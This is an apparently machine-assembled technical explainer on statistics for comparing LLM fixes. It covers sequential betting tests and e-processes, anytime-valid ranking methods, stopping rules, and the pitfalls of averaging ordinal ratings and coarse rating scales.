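With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.21 and 16. The test needs about 23 judgments on average if the true win rate is 70%, and about 15 if it is 50%. A test with a fixed number of judgments needs about 37 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer judgments on average under either hypothesis.

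The value of β applies only to a win rate of 70%. If the new fix truly wins 60% of comparisons, the test detects the improvement only about a third of the time.

### Betting against a tie

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that Wald's test without its lower threshold is an example of testing with an e-process. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid however often the developer looks. Statisticians often describe it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the new fix will win the next comparison, at odds that are fair if the two fixes are equal. After judgment t, the wealth is

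Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λ(yₜ − 1/2)),

where yₜ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 2, sets the size of the bet. Setting λ to 0.8 gives Wald's factors of 1.4 and 0.6. The developer declares the new fix better once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If the new fix is no better than the old one, each factor has an expected value of at most 1. No way of betting or stopping can then raise the expected wealth above 1. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the expected wealth on quitting would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. Jean Ville proved the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939:

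P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The inequality covers the whole sequence of judgments at once, so it still holds when the developer stops, whatever the reason. The developer may also change λ before each judgment based on earlier verdicts. A developer who runs out of money with a wealth of 8 can buy more judgments later and continue from 8.

With λ = 0.8, nine straight wins bring the wealth to 1.4⁹ = 20.7, so judging can stop after nine comparisons. With three losses, it takes 14 wins, which give 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6³ = 24. Each loss cancels about one and a half wins. If the new fix truly wins 70% of comparisons, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

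0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082

per judgment. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 36 judgments. The freedom to look at any time has a price. After exactly 100 comparisons, a one-sided test planned for that moment requires 59 wins, while a wealth of 20 requires 64.

The bet should also suit the true win rate p. The best choice is λ = 4p − 2, but the developer doesn't know p. The next table gives the approximate expected number of judgments needed to reach a wealth of 20 with three different bets:

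| True win rate | λ = 0.8 (suits 70%) | λ = 0.4 (suits 60%) | λ = 0.2 (suits 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 30 | 54 |
| 70% | 36 | 49 | 85 |
| 60% | may never reach it | 149 | 199 |
| 55% | may never reach it | may never reach it | 598 |

If the bet is too large, it loses so much on each judgment against the fix that the wealth tends to shrink even though the fix is better, whereas a bet that is too small only increases the number of judgments needed.

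Khosravi and Huo divide the initial wealth among five betting strategies, which stake between 3% and 50% of their wealth each time, and use the average to avoid relying on one bet size. An average of e-processes is itself an e-process. If only one of the five strategies bets well, it must reach 100 to bring the average to 20. At a 70% win rate, this requires at most (ln 5)/0.082, or about 20, more judgments than the best strategy would need alone.

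This test suits judgments of the form "this one is better" because the bet depends only on which output won. It requires that an inferior fix have at most an even chance of winning the next comparison, whatever the earlier results. Drawing a new prompt and a new judge at random for each comparison meets this requirement.

Repeated verdicts on the same conversation can break that condition. Suppose a judge compares two fixes at every turn of a ten-turn dialogue, and one fix wins all ten because it happens to suit that dialogue. If the developer treats the turns as separate judgments, the wealth rises to 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29, which is enough to declare a winner from a single dialogue.

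Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that methods which treat dependent dialogue turns as independent certify false differences (*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*). To avoid this, they average the scores within a dialogue and bet once on the average. They also warn that a finished table of scores can't show whether the runs behind it were independent. For example, runs with different random seeds may still share a cache.

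### Intervals and fixed standards

An e-process can test any possible pass rate m if the gambler bets on y − m instead of y − 1/2. A developer can run this test for every m, with bets in both directions, and keep the values for which the wealth has stayed below 20. These values form an interval that the developer can recompute after each judgment, which produces a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build such intervals in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, including when the evaluator actively chooses the questions.

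LUCB's stopping rule needs margins of this kind. For a pass rate near one half, an ordinary 95% interval after 100 judgments extends about 0.10 on either side of the average, while a standard confidence sequence tuned for that sample size extends about 0.15.

A developer may need only a fix that is safe enough, rather than the best one. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (2025) uses e-processes to choose settings whose risk is below a given limit, with fewer rounds of testing than an earlier method based on p-values. Suppose the limit is a 10% rate of sycophantic replies and the developer hopes for 2%. Each acceptable reply multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each sycophantic reply multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The ratio passes 20 after 36 acceptable replies in a row. If the true rate is 2%, it takes about 58 replies on average to reach 20.

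### From one comparison to sixteen candidates

With 16 candidates, there are 240 possible claims of the form "this fix beats that one", counting both directions. The simplest way to limit the chance of any false claim to 5% is to divide that 5% equally among them, so the wealth behind each claim must reach 240/0.05 = 4,800. The expected number of judgments grows only with the logarithm of this threshold. At a 70% win rate, it rises from 36 to about 103 for one comparison. A developer who compares 15 new fixes only with the existing system needs a threshold of 300, which takes about 69 judgments per fix.

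In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this division to people's choices between two models' answers. Their method, SERPANT, maintains an e-process for each ordered pair of models. It uses past results to choose the next pair in a kind of tournament, and the error guarantee still holds under this adaptive choice. Early stopping can save much of the cost of human annotation. If SERPANT has certified that A beats B and B beats C, it also infers that A beats C, which is sound only if the judges' preferences contain no cycles.

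The certified claims usually form a partial order, in which some pairs remain unresolved. Gao and colleagues draw this order as a graph with an arrow from each certified winner to the loser. The graph gives every candidate a range of possible ranks. For example, if two of the other 15 fixes are certifiably better than a given fix and nine are certifiably worse, it ranks between 3rd and 7th.

Gao and colleagues compared ten models on school mathematics problems, and their test certified 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs of the benchmark. The strongest competing method needed three times as many runs. Single runs without the test were less reliable, and 9 of 20 gave a different ranking from the one over all 20, always in the order of the same three closely matched models.

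Dividing the error rate equally wastes some of it, because many combinations of false claims can't occur together. Khosravi and Huo therefore test whole orderings of the candidates, with ties allowed. For each possible ordering, they average the wealths for all the claims that would be false if that ordering were correct. They discard the ordering when this average reaches 20, and they certify a claim once every remaining ordering agrees with it. Three candidates have 13 possible orderings, but eight have 545,835, so larger fields require a shortcut or integer programming. The method certifies every pair that equal division would certify from the same wealths, and sometimes more.

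They tested the method on the recorded answers of 395 language models to six benchmarks. Deciding whether each model belonged to the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation on MMLU, because most models were far from the boundary. The same decision took 31% for the twenty highest-scoring models alone. Halfway through MMLU, the method had certified half of the true differences among those twenty, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it had certified almost none.

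Khosravi and Huo's guarantee holds no matter how strongly the models' scores on a question depend on one another. It requires a fixed list of models, scores between 0 and 1, and questions in random order. Every model still under evaluation must answer each question. The developer may drop a model at any time based on the scores so far, so the method works with successive rejects and similar elimination rules. The guarantee doesn't apply to judgments that compare two outputs.

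*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) allows a model to skip questions and return later. Its method, PACE, sets up one e-process for each possible set of k top models. If only the best fix matters, there are 16 hypotheses, one for each fix that could be the best. PACE returns a wrong answer only if it rejects the true hypothesis, so it can use the threshold of 20 for all 16 without dividing the error rate.

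For each new question, PACE collects answers mainly from the models whose place in the top group is still uncertain. It then bets on the difference between their scores on that question, which helps when their results are correlated. In a simulation with 12 models, strong correlation reduced the average number of questions from 2,138 to 480.

On the same six benchmarks, with 15 models at a time, PACE identified the top five with 35.5% to 38.4% fewer model answers than the version of Khosravi and Huo's method that drops models early. Deciding whether one particular model belonged to the top five took 45.6% to 68.4% fewer. The guarantee assumes that questions are independent draws from one unchanging population, so it would not cover judges who become stricter during the study.

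### When the leaders are nearly tied

No valid method can promise to stop if the candidates at the boundary are exactly equal. Kuang and Xia prove that if a procedure's error rate is at most α whenever there is a gap, then it runs forever with probability at least 1 − 2α when there is no gap, or at least 90% for α = 0.05. Near ties can also take very long to resolve. Among the twenty best models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the fifth led the sixth by 0.06 percentage points, and PACE needed an average of 2.14 million questions, drawn repeatedly from the same benchmark, to identify the top five.

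Asking a narrower question can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In another simulation, the third and fourth of 12 models differed in accuracy by only 0.005. PACE needed about 183,000 model answers to find the top three, but only 460 to establish that the best model was one of them. A developer with a favorite fix can therefore test whether it belongs to the top group without identifying the rest of the group.

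A developer can also settle for a fix that is nearly the best. The test then has to reject the hypothesis that a rival beats the leader at least 55% of the time. If the two are exactly tied, the test still ends, after about 600 comparisons on average. Capping the number of judgments is valid too, because the guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping, but some pairs will then remain unresolved.

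### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Another approach is to stop when the estimate for a candidate is precise enough, whether or not there is a winner. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute. At regular intervals during an evaluation, optstop fits a Bayesian model, which updates a prior distribution for the average score with the data to produce a posterior distribution. Sampling stops when the 97% credible interval, a range containing 97% of the posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

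Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, pairing each type of score (pass-or-fail, ordinal and continuous) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts with ten attempts at each, or about 2,000 planned trials. The required width was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch ran every trial and then worked out where optstop would have stopped.

The width rule would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. These percentages depend on the large number of trials in the original plan. Even the pass-or-fail setting that stopped earliest used 318 trials, over three times the 100 judgments our developer has for each fix. The rule also requires measuring a hopeless fix as precisely as a promising one.

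For ordinal scores, such as grades from 0 to 10, optstop doesn't treat the steps between grades as equal. It estimates the most common grade and stops when the interval for that grade is narrow and the grades are reasonably concentrated. If the grades are spread out, it can stop once it has estimated their spread precisely. In the middling ordinal setting, this second condition ended sampling after 857 trials.

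The most common grade can be a poor basis for choosing a fix, because two fixes may both receive mostly 8s while one receives many more 1s. It also differs from the average when grades are skewed. Pilditch replayed each ordinal setting in 15 random orders. At high performance, the early interval for the most common grade contained the full run's average only once.

If the estimated score is below 1%, the optstop package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, because a short run may contain none of the rare successes. A test on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65% applied this adjustment to estimates below 10%. Sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the adjustment, but continued for 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8% with it. The package makes no similar adjustment near 100%, so a developer looking for rare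 harmful replies should score a harmful reply as 1 and an acceptable one as 0.

Pilditch uses the stopping rule principle to justify stopping at any time. A posterior depends only on the prior and the observed data, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. Two developers who have both seen 60 wins and 40 losses should reach the same conclusion, even if one planned 100 comparisons and the other stopped on a whim. It also follows that if true win rates were distributed exactly as the prior assumes, on average 97% of the 97% intervals would contain the true win rate under any stopping rule.

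A posterior probability doesn't guarantee a long-run error rate at any particular win rate. Suppose two fixes are equally good, and a developer with a flat prior stops as soon as either fix has a 97.5% posterior probability of being better. The results that meet this threshold are almost the same as those that give a two-sided p-value of 0.05, so after 20 looks at the data the chance of a false winner is about 25%. The flat prior gives exact ties a probability of zero, so these errors don't affect the posterior's average accuracy under that prior. But near ties are common among variants of one model.

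Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less risky than stopping when one candidate is ahead, because the interval's width depends mostly on the amount of data and not on which candidate leads. When Pilditch replayed the six pass-or-fail and continuous settings in random orders, all 90 early intervals contained the score from the full run. But that score can differ from the true average for all possible prompts, and in a separate simulation without early stopping, 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time.

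The random choice of prompts could account for most of this shortfall. The interval is for the average over the prompts tried, and in this simulation the choice of prompts added as much variance as the random outcomes on each prompt. This extra variance alone would reduce coverage to about 82%.

A Bayesian developer can still get a long-run guarantee by stopping on a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis is that the fixes are exactly tied, and the other is that the new fix is better, with a fixed prior over win rates above 50%. This Bayes factor is an average of the wealth of many gamblers, each betting in a way suited to a different win rate, so it is an e-process. Stopping when it reaches 20 limits the chance of declaring a false winner to 5% whenever the new fix's true win rate is 50% or less.

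## What can be concluded when judgments are ordered categories instead of numbers?

The guarantees so far apply to averages of numbers, but a judge who calls a reply "acceptable" has only placed it between "bad" and "good". To average such ratings, a developer has to give each category a score, and the choice of scores can decide which fix wins. Suppose judges have rated so many replies from two fixes, A and B, that the following shares are practically exact:

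| | Bad | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 55% |

B produces more good replies and also more bad ones. Which fix is better depends on how the developer compares them:

| Comparison | A | B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | 2.30 | 2.35 | B |
| Average with scores 1, 4, 5 | 4.10 | 3.95 | A |
| Median rating | acceptable | good | B |
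| Share of bad replies | 10% | 20% | A |
| Chance of the higher rating in a random pair | 28% | 35.5% | B |

In the remaining 36.5% of random pairs, the two ratings are equal.

More ratings wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because none of them comes from sampling error. With 4,500 ratings of each fix, scoring the categories 1, 2 and 3 would typically give B a lead that is significant at the 0.1% level. Scoring the same ratings 1, 4 and 5 would give A an even more significant lead.

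### When every scoring gives the same order

Some pairs of candidates have the same order whatever the scores, provided that a better category always gets a higher score. To see which pairs these are, think of each reply as starting with the lowest score and gaining one step for every category boundary it clears. Let sₖ be the score of category k, and let F_A(k) and F_B(k) be the shares of each fix's ratings in category k or below. Then

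average of B − average of A = Σₖ (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ)·(F_A(k) − F_B(k)),

where the sum runs over the boundaries between neighboring categories.

The scores affect the difference between the averages only through the steps sₖ₊₁ − sₖ, which are always positive. If B clears every boundary at least as often as A, and some boundary more often, every term in that difference is zero or positive, and B has the higher average under any increasing scores. B then first-order stochastically dominates A. If A clears even one boundary more often than B, making that step large enough gives A the higher average. B therefore has the higher average under all increasing scores exactly when it dominates A.

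Fix B's advantage over fix A is 0.15 times the step from acceptable to good, minus 0.10 times the step from bad to acceptable. A is better if the step from bad to acceptable is more than 1.5 times the step from acceptable to good.

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) derives the condition in this form for surveys of happiness. One of its examples has the same structure as A and B. As income per head grew in the United States between 1973 and 2006, fewer people said they were "not too happy", but fewer also said they were "very happy". Average happiness fell slightly if the steps between answers are equal. It rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

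### What the ordered logit model adds

A developer can try to estimate where the categories lie instead of choosing scores for them. In ordered logit and ordered probit models, each reply has a latent quality on a continuous scale, and cutpoints divide this scale into categories. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) illustrates this with a standard normal distribution. If 10% of ratings fall in the lowest category and 15% in the next, the cutpoints are −1.28 and −0.67, because 10% and 25% of the distribution lie below those values.

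To compare candidates, the usual model gives each one an average latent quality θ and uses the same cutpoints τₖ for all of them:

P(rating in category k or below) = F(τₖ − θ).

F is a logistic curve in the logit model and a normal curve in the probit model. Software finds the cutpoints and θ values that best fit all the ratings.

The model allows unequal steps between categories, but it assumes that judges apply the same cutpoints to every candidate, that the distribution of latent quality has the chosen shape, and that candidates differ only by a shift along the scale. A shift to the right raises the share of ratings above every boundary, so the model assumes that if two candidates have different values of θ, one dominates the other. This fails for A and B, where neither dominates.

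In the logit model, switching from A to B must multiply the odds of clearing every boundary by the same factor. In the actual ratings, the odds of avoiding a bad reply fall from 9 to 4, while the odds of a good reply rise from 0.67 to 1.22. The fitted factor falls between these two changes, at about 1.3, so the model ranks B first. It predicts that 17% of A's replies and 13% of B's are bad, when the true shares are 10% and 20%. A developer who looked only at the estimated θ would miss that B doubles the rate of bad replies.

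If the shift assumption is roughly right, the model gets somewhat more precision from the same ratings because it combines evidence from all the boundaries. With shares like these and a small true difference, using only the boundary between acceptable and good would take about 12% more ratings for the same precision.

### Why a better model does not settle the order of averages

A more flexible probit model lets each candidate have its own standard deviation as well as its own average. If the "acceptable" category runs from 0 to 1 on the latent scale, the model reproduces the shares exactly when A has an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.65, and B has an average of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 1.40. B has the higher average in this model.

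Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that the order of latent averages is still arbitrary unless one latent distribution dominates the other. The latent scale has no natural unit, so we can stretch some parts of it more than others and move the cutpoints to match. This leaves every rating unchanged but can reverse the order of the averages. If two normal distributions have different spreads, neither dominates the other, because their cumulative curves always cross.

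A simple rescaling is enough to reverse the order. Replace latent quality x with −exp(−cx), which makes improvements at the bottom of the scale count for more than improvements at the top. For a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is −exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2), so a large spread lowers it. The averages of the two fixes are equal when

c = 2(μ_B − μ_A)/(σ_B² − σ_A²) = 0.45.

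For any larger c, A is ahead. At c = 0.45, each unit of latent quality counts for about 1.6 times as much as the next unit up, so the ranking can reverse without an extreme scale.

Estimated spreads are almost never identical, so such a rescaling almost always exists. The working-paper version, Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2014), proves the result for any family of unbounded distributions that differ only in center and spread, including the logistic. It also gives a case where the flexible probit model reverses an order that every set of scores supports. In one group, 20% of people are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy. In the other, the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. The first group has more very happy people but gets the lower latent average, −0.18 compared with −0.14. This happens because the model fits a wider spread to the group with more very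 happy people, and when more than half of a group is below zero, a wider spread lowers its average.

In the published paper, Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research. Their tests rejected the conditions for a safe ranking in all nine, and plausible rescalings reversed the standard results. The tests also consistently rejected the hypothesis that different groups use the same cutpoints.

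Kaiser and Vendrik replied that many of these reversals depend on assumptions about people nobody has observed. If one group is more often above every category boundary, its average score will be higher under any scoring that keeps the categories in order. The probit model can still reverse the ranking of the groups, but only through the far tails of the fitted curves, where the ratings contain no information. They also pointed out that some reversals require strange scales. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, an exponential rescaling with c = 1 makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1.

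Neither objection makes B's lead over A reliable. A ranks higher at one of the two observed boundaries and B at the other, and it isn't strange for one step to be 1.5 times as large as another. Kaiser and Vendrik accepted that a ratio of 2.11 might be plausible in their example with income and happiness, although no scoring made the rise in happiness statistically significant.

In another response, *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (2019), Chen, Oparina and colleagues proposed comparing medians instead of averages, because the middle reply stays in the middle under any increasing rescaling. In a normal or logistic distribution the median equals the average, so a developer can read the estimates of 0.83 and 1.18 as medians and still conclude that B is ahead. All nine results that Bond and Lang reversed still hold for medians, provided the model allows unequal spreads.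 But a median is a poor guide to safety, because it doesn't change if half of the replies below it go from slightly disappointing to dangerous.

### How unequal the steps are in practice

A reversal is less worrying if it requires an implausible scale than if it requires only a slightly uneven one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) measures a scale's unevenness as the standard deviation of the steps between scores, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could take. This index is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range.

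In one survey, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the eleven possible ratings on a line so that the distances between them matched what they had meant. After excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks and adjusting for low effort, the average index was 0.17. About 36% wanted equal steps, and very few people had an index above 0.5. Other methods, including one in which people rated their own height on a scale and then reported it in ordinary units, gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

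Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and searched for the least uneven scale that would reverse each estimate's sign. Some increasing scale could reverse about 60% of them, but only about 25% could be reversed by a scale with an unevenness index in the plausible range, which they put at 0.15 to 0.20. Research on other attitudes has the same problem. In the five leading economics journals, some increasing scale could reverse 41% of the estimates on wellbeing, 56% of those on attitudes to risk and 58% of those on trust.

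Statistically stronger results were much more robust to changes of scale. Of the main estimates with a p-value below 0.001, 95% stayed below 0.05 under every increasing scale. Among those that started between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% could lose significance under a plausible scale. Even when the direction of an effect was robust, its relative size depended on the scale. On average, the estimated effect of unemployment ranged from two to five times that of a one-unit rise in log income across plausible scales. A developer should likewise be wary of saying that one fix improves ratings twice as much as another.

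With three categories, the index is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum. The order of A and B reverses at 0.20, the upper end of the plausible range, while the scores 1, 4 and 5 have an index of 0.50. However, the survey measured a scale with eleven options, and Kaiser and Vendrik's review suggests that people depart further from equal steps when they have only three. A small p-value doesn't guarantee the order either, because enough ratings would make the p-value for B's lead as small as we like, and a mildly uneven scale would still reverse that lead.

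### Targets that need no distances

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a target that depends only on the order of the categories. The simplest is the share of replies rated at or above a fixed threshold. Each rating then becomes a yes-or-no outcome and the share is the average of those outcomes, so Hoeffding's inequality, the elimination rules, Track-and-Stop and the betting tests apply unchanged.

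If replies must be at least acceptable, 90% of A's pass and 80% of B's do, and 300 ratings of each are enough for Hoeffding's bound to limit the chance of ranking the two wrongly to 5%. If replies must be good, B leads instead, with 55% passing to A's 40%, and 134 ratings of each are enough. The developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards would mean choosing the winner. Testing both thresholds and splitting the 5% equally between them raises the larger requirement from 300 ratings of each to 369.

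Thresholds suit safety work when one boundary matters far more than the rest, such as the one between a harmful reply and a harmless one. But they don't capture any other differences, so a fix that turned half of A's acceptable replies into good ones would leave the 90% measure unchanged.

To certify that one candidate dominates another, a developer can test the difference at every boundary and require every test to succeed. Each test can use the full 5% error rate. If the claim of dominance is false, there is at least one boundary where the claimed winner isn't ahead, and the test at that boundary wrongly succeeds at most 5% of the time. The number of ratings needed is determined by the boundary where the two candidates differ least.

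*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2021) bounds the share of ratings at or below each category, for all categories at once. The bound works for any ordered categories and remains valid however often the developer checks the results. At 95% confidence, it extends about 27 percentage points on either side of the observed shares after 100 ratings and 9 points after 1,000, which is about twice as wide as the standard bound for a single planned check.

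A developer can drop any dominated candidate without debating scores, because it loses whichever scores are used. Several candidates may remain, none of which dominates another, and A and B would both be among them.

Estimating the chance that one fix gets a higher rating than the other doesn't require distances between categories either. The developer draws one rating of each fix at random and treats the pair as a comparison that B wins, loses or ties, so the betting test works unchanged. If a tie counts as half a win, B's win rate is 53.75%. That is only 0.0375 above one half, so the developer needs 1,066 pairs for Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of a wrong order at 5%. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses the ratings more efficiently because it compares every rating of one fix with every rating of the other.

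Some rank-based tests still assume that the distances between categories are meaningful. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, often used when both fixes answer the same prompts, subtracts one rating from the other and then ranks the differences. It therefore treats a change from 1 to 3 as larger than a change from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers on human-computer interaction that analyzed ordered ratings, and found that 319 of 527 tests assumed meaningful distances. Of those 319, 154 used methods usually considered safe for ordinal data.

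With more than two candidates, comparing them in pairs by which is more likely to get the higher rating may not produce an order, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

### Choosing by a quantile

The q-quantile of a candidate's ratings is the lowest category for which at least a share q of the ratings are in that category or below it. The median is the 0.5-quantile. A developer who worries about bad replies can choose a lower q. At q = 0.15, A's quantile is acceptable and B's is bad, so A ranks higher.

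Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how to find the candidate with the highest quantile under fixed confidence. Their rule judges every surviving candidate once per round. After n rounds with K candidates, it sorts each candidate's ratings and reads off two of them, at positions n(q − D) and n(q + D), where

D = √(ln(4Kn²/δ)/(2n)).

The true quantile lies between these two ratings with high probability. The rule drops a candidate when its upper rating is no higher than another candidate's lower rating. The guarantee again comes from yes-or-no outcomes. Each rating either falls at or below a given category or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in the count of ratings that do.

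The gap in this problem is roughly the share of ratings that would have to change category to reverse the order of the two quantiles. For A's median to exceed B's, slightly more than 10% of A's ratings would have to move from "acceptable" to "good", and 5% of B's would have to leave "good". The gap is the larger of the two, 0.10. Because it doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are, it would be the same if "good" were only slightly better than "acceptable".

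With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of judgments is at most on the order of

Σᵢ ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ²,

where the sum runs over the candidates other than the best. Nikolakakis and colleagues also constructed cases in which any reliable rule needs a number proportional to the sum of 1/Δᵢ², so the dependence on the gap is the same as for averages. If the gap is zero, no number of ratings can reliably identify the better candidate.

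If the observed shares matched the true ones, this rule would need about 940 ratings of each fix to choose B by its median at δ = 0.05. Howard and Ramdas derived narrower intervals that would reduce this to about 410. They also adapted LUCB, which collects judgments of the leader and its closest challenger, to quantiles. In simulations, their version needed between a fiftieth and a fifth as many samples as earlier methods. *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (2020) addresses the problem when the number of judgments is fixed in advance.

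Quantiles work less well when there are few categories, because many candidates tie. With three categories there are only three possible medians, so at least six of 16 fixes must have the same one. A fix with 51% good replies has the same median as one with 95%, but not as one with 49%. Howard and Ramdas's method lets the developer set a tolerance so that sampling ends even when candidates tie, but it may return any of the tied candidates. The share of replies rated above a threshold would easily separate the fixes with 51% and 95% and needs no stronger assumption, so it is usually the better target for short scales.

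### The case for averaging anyway

According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that statistical methods that assume distances between categories are wrong for answers to a single rating question, but still dispute whether they are wrong for a sum over several questions. The objection is that nobody knows how far apart the categories lie in the judge's mind. A developer may not need to know this, because they can instead set the scores by how much each kind of reply is worth to them, which is a value judgment and doesn't have to match anyone's feelings.

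Suppose the developer values a bad reply at 0, an acceptable one at 0.75 and a good one at 1. This is equivalent to scoring them 1, 4 and 5, then rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. The average score is then the expected value of a reply, 0.775 for A and 0.7375 for B. Every guarantee for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 applies to it, provided that the developer sets the scores before seeing the results. Hoeffding's bound on the probability of ranking A and B in the wrong order falls to 5% after 2,131 ratings of each fix, or 4,794 if the scores are equally spaced. Both numbers are larger than for a single threshold because A's advantage at one boundary and B's at the other partly cancel.

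Averaging also requires the developer to state how many extra good replies would make up for one more bad one. A threshold sets this trade-off too, but less openly, by giving all the weight to one boundary. Equal steps between categories are a reasonable starting point when the aim is to reflect what judges meant, since most people in Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey used the scale in nearly equal steps. They are harder to defend when a bad reply does harm that the judge doesn't experience, such as by encouraging a user's delusion.

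Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend reporting the result with equal steps, together with the least uneven scale that would reverse it. For the two fixes, the developer would report that B leads with equal steps, but A leads if the step from bad to acceptable is worth more than 1.5 times the step from acceptable to good.

People who disagree about the exact scores may still agree on a range for their ratio. The difference between two averages is linear in the scores, so a fix that has the better average at both ends of the range also has it everywhere in between. If everyone puts the ratio between 2 and 4, the developer needs to test only those two values, and A is better at both. If the range is 1 to 2, B is better at one end and A at the other, so the developer has to decide how bad a bad reply is before choosing.

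## How much do coarse scales and uneven raters cost?

Coarse ratings make it slower to find the order of two candidates, even when that order is the same under every scoring. A judge may like one "good" reply much better than another, but both get the same rating. The developer therefore needs more judgments, and how many more depends on the number of categories and where the boundaries between them fall.

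### The detail that a category loses

Suppose the quality that judges perceive in a candidate's outputs is normally distributed with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ. If judges could report this quality exactly, the average of n reports would estimate θ with variance σ²/n. In practice they report only a category, and we assume the developer knows the boundaries between categories.

Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about θ. With many observations, the best estimate has a variance of 1 divided by n times the information. An exact report has information 1/σ². Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, give the general formula for an observation sorted into categories. For a normal distribution, the share of the exact report's information that survives is

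share kept = Σₖ (φ(zₖ₋₁) − φ(zₖ))²/pₖ,

where zₖ is the upper boundary of category k, in standard deviations from the average, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and pₖ is the share of outputs in category k.

Dividing φ(zₖ₋₁) − φ(zₖ) by pₖ gives the average quality of the outputs in category k, in standard deviations from θ. The share kept is therefore the part of the variance that lies between categories, and the share lost is the part that remains within them. The best boundaries make the within-category variance as small as possible. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, computed these minimums, which give the following results:

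| Categories | Best division of the outputs (%) | Information kept | Judgments worth 100 exact measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50, 50 | 64% | 157 |
| 3 | 27, 46, 27 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 16, 34, 34, 16 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | 11, 24, 30, 24, 11 | 92% | 109 |
| 7 | 5, 14, 20, 22, 20, 14, 5 | 96% | 105 |

A two-category scale keeps at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in an unrounded judgment. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that yes-or-no questions can't do better, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Adding a third category provides most of the gain from a finer scale, and going from five to seven reduces the number of judgments needed by only about 4%.

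A coarse scale can still be the better choice if judges use it faster. *Quick powerful tests with grouped data* analyzes this trade-off for statistical tests in general. According to the table, pass-or-fail verdicts reach the same precision as five-point ratings in less total judging time if each verdict takes less than 69% as long as a rating.

These figures assume a normal curve. With a logistic curve, the best single threshold keeps 75% of the information. Cabral Farias and Brossier note that with the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, the best threshold loses none.

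### When nearly every output passes

The best boundaries depend on θ, which the developer doesn't know. A pass mark that suits an average fix is too easy for a good one, and its verdicts then reveal much less:

| Share of outputs that pass | Distance of the threshold from the average | Information kept | Judgments worth 100 exact measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 84% | 1 standard deviation | 44% | 228 |
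| 95% | 1.6 | 22% | 447 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 13% | 763 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 7% | 1,394 |

This is a ceiling effect. Suppose a second fix is better by a tenth of a standard deviation. With the threshold at the average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 54%. With the threshold two standard deviations below the average, it rises from 97.7% to 98.2%. Near the ceiling, random error in the pass rate is more than three times smaller, but the difference to detect is eight times smaller.

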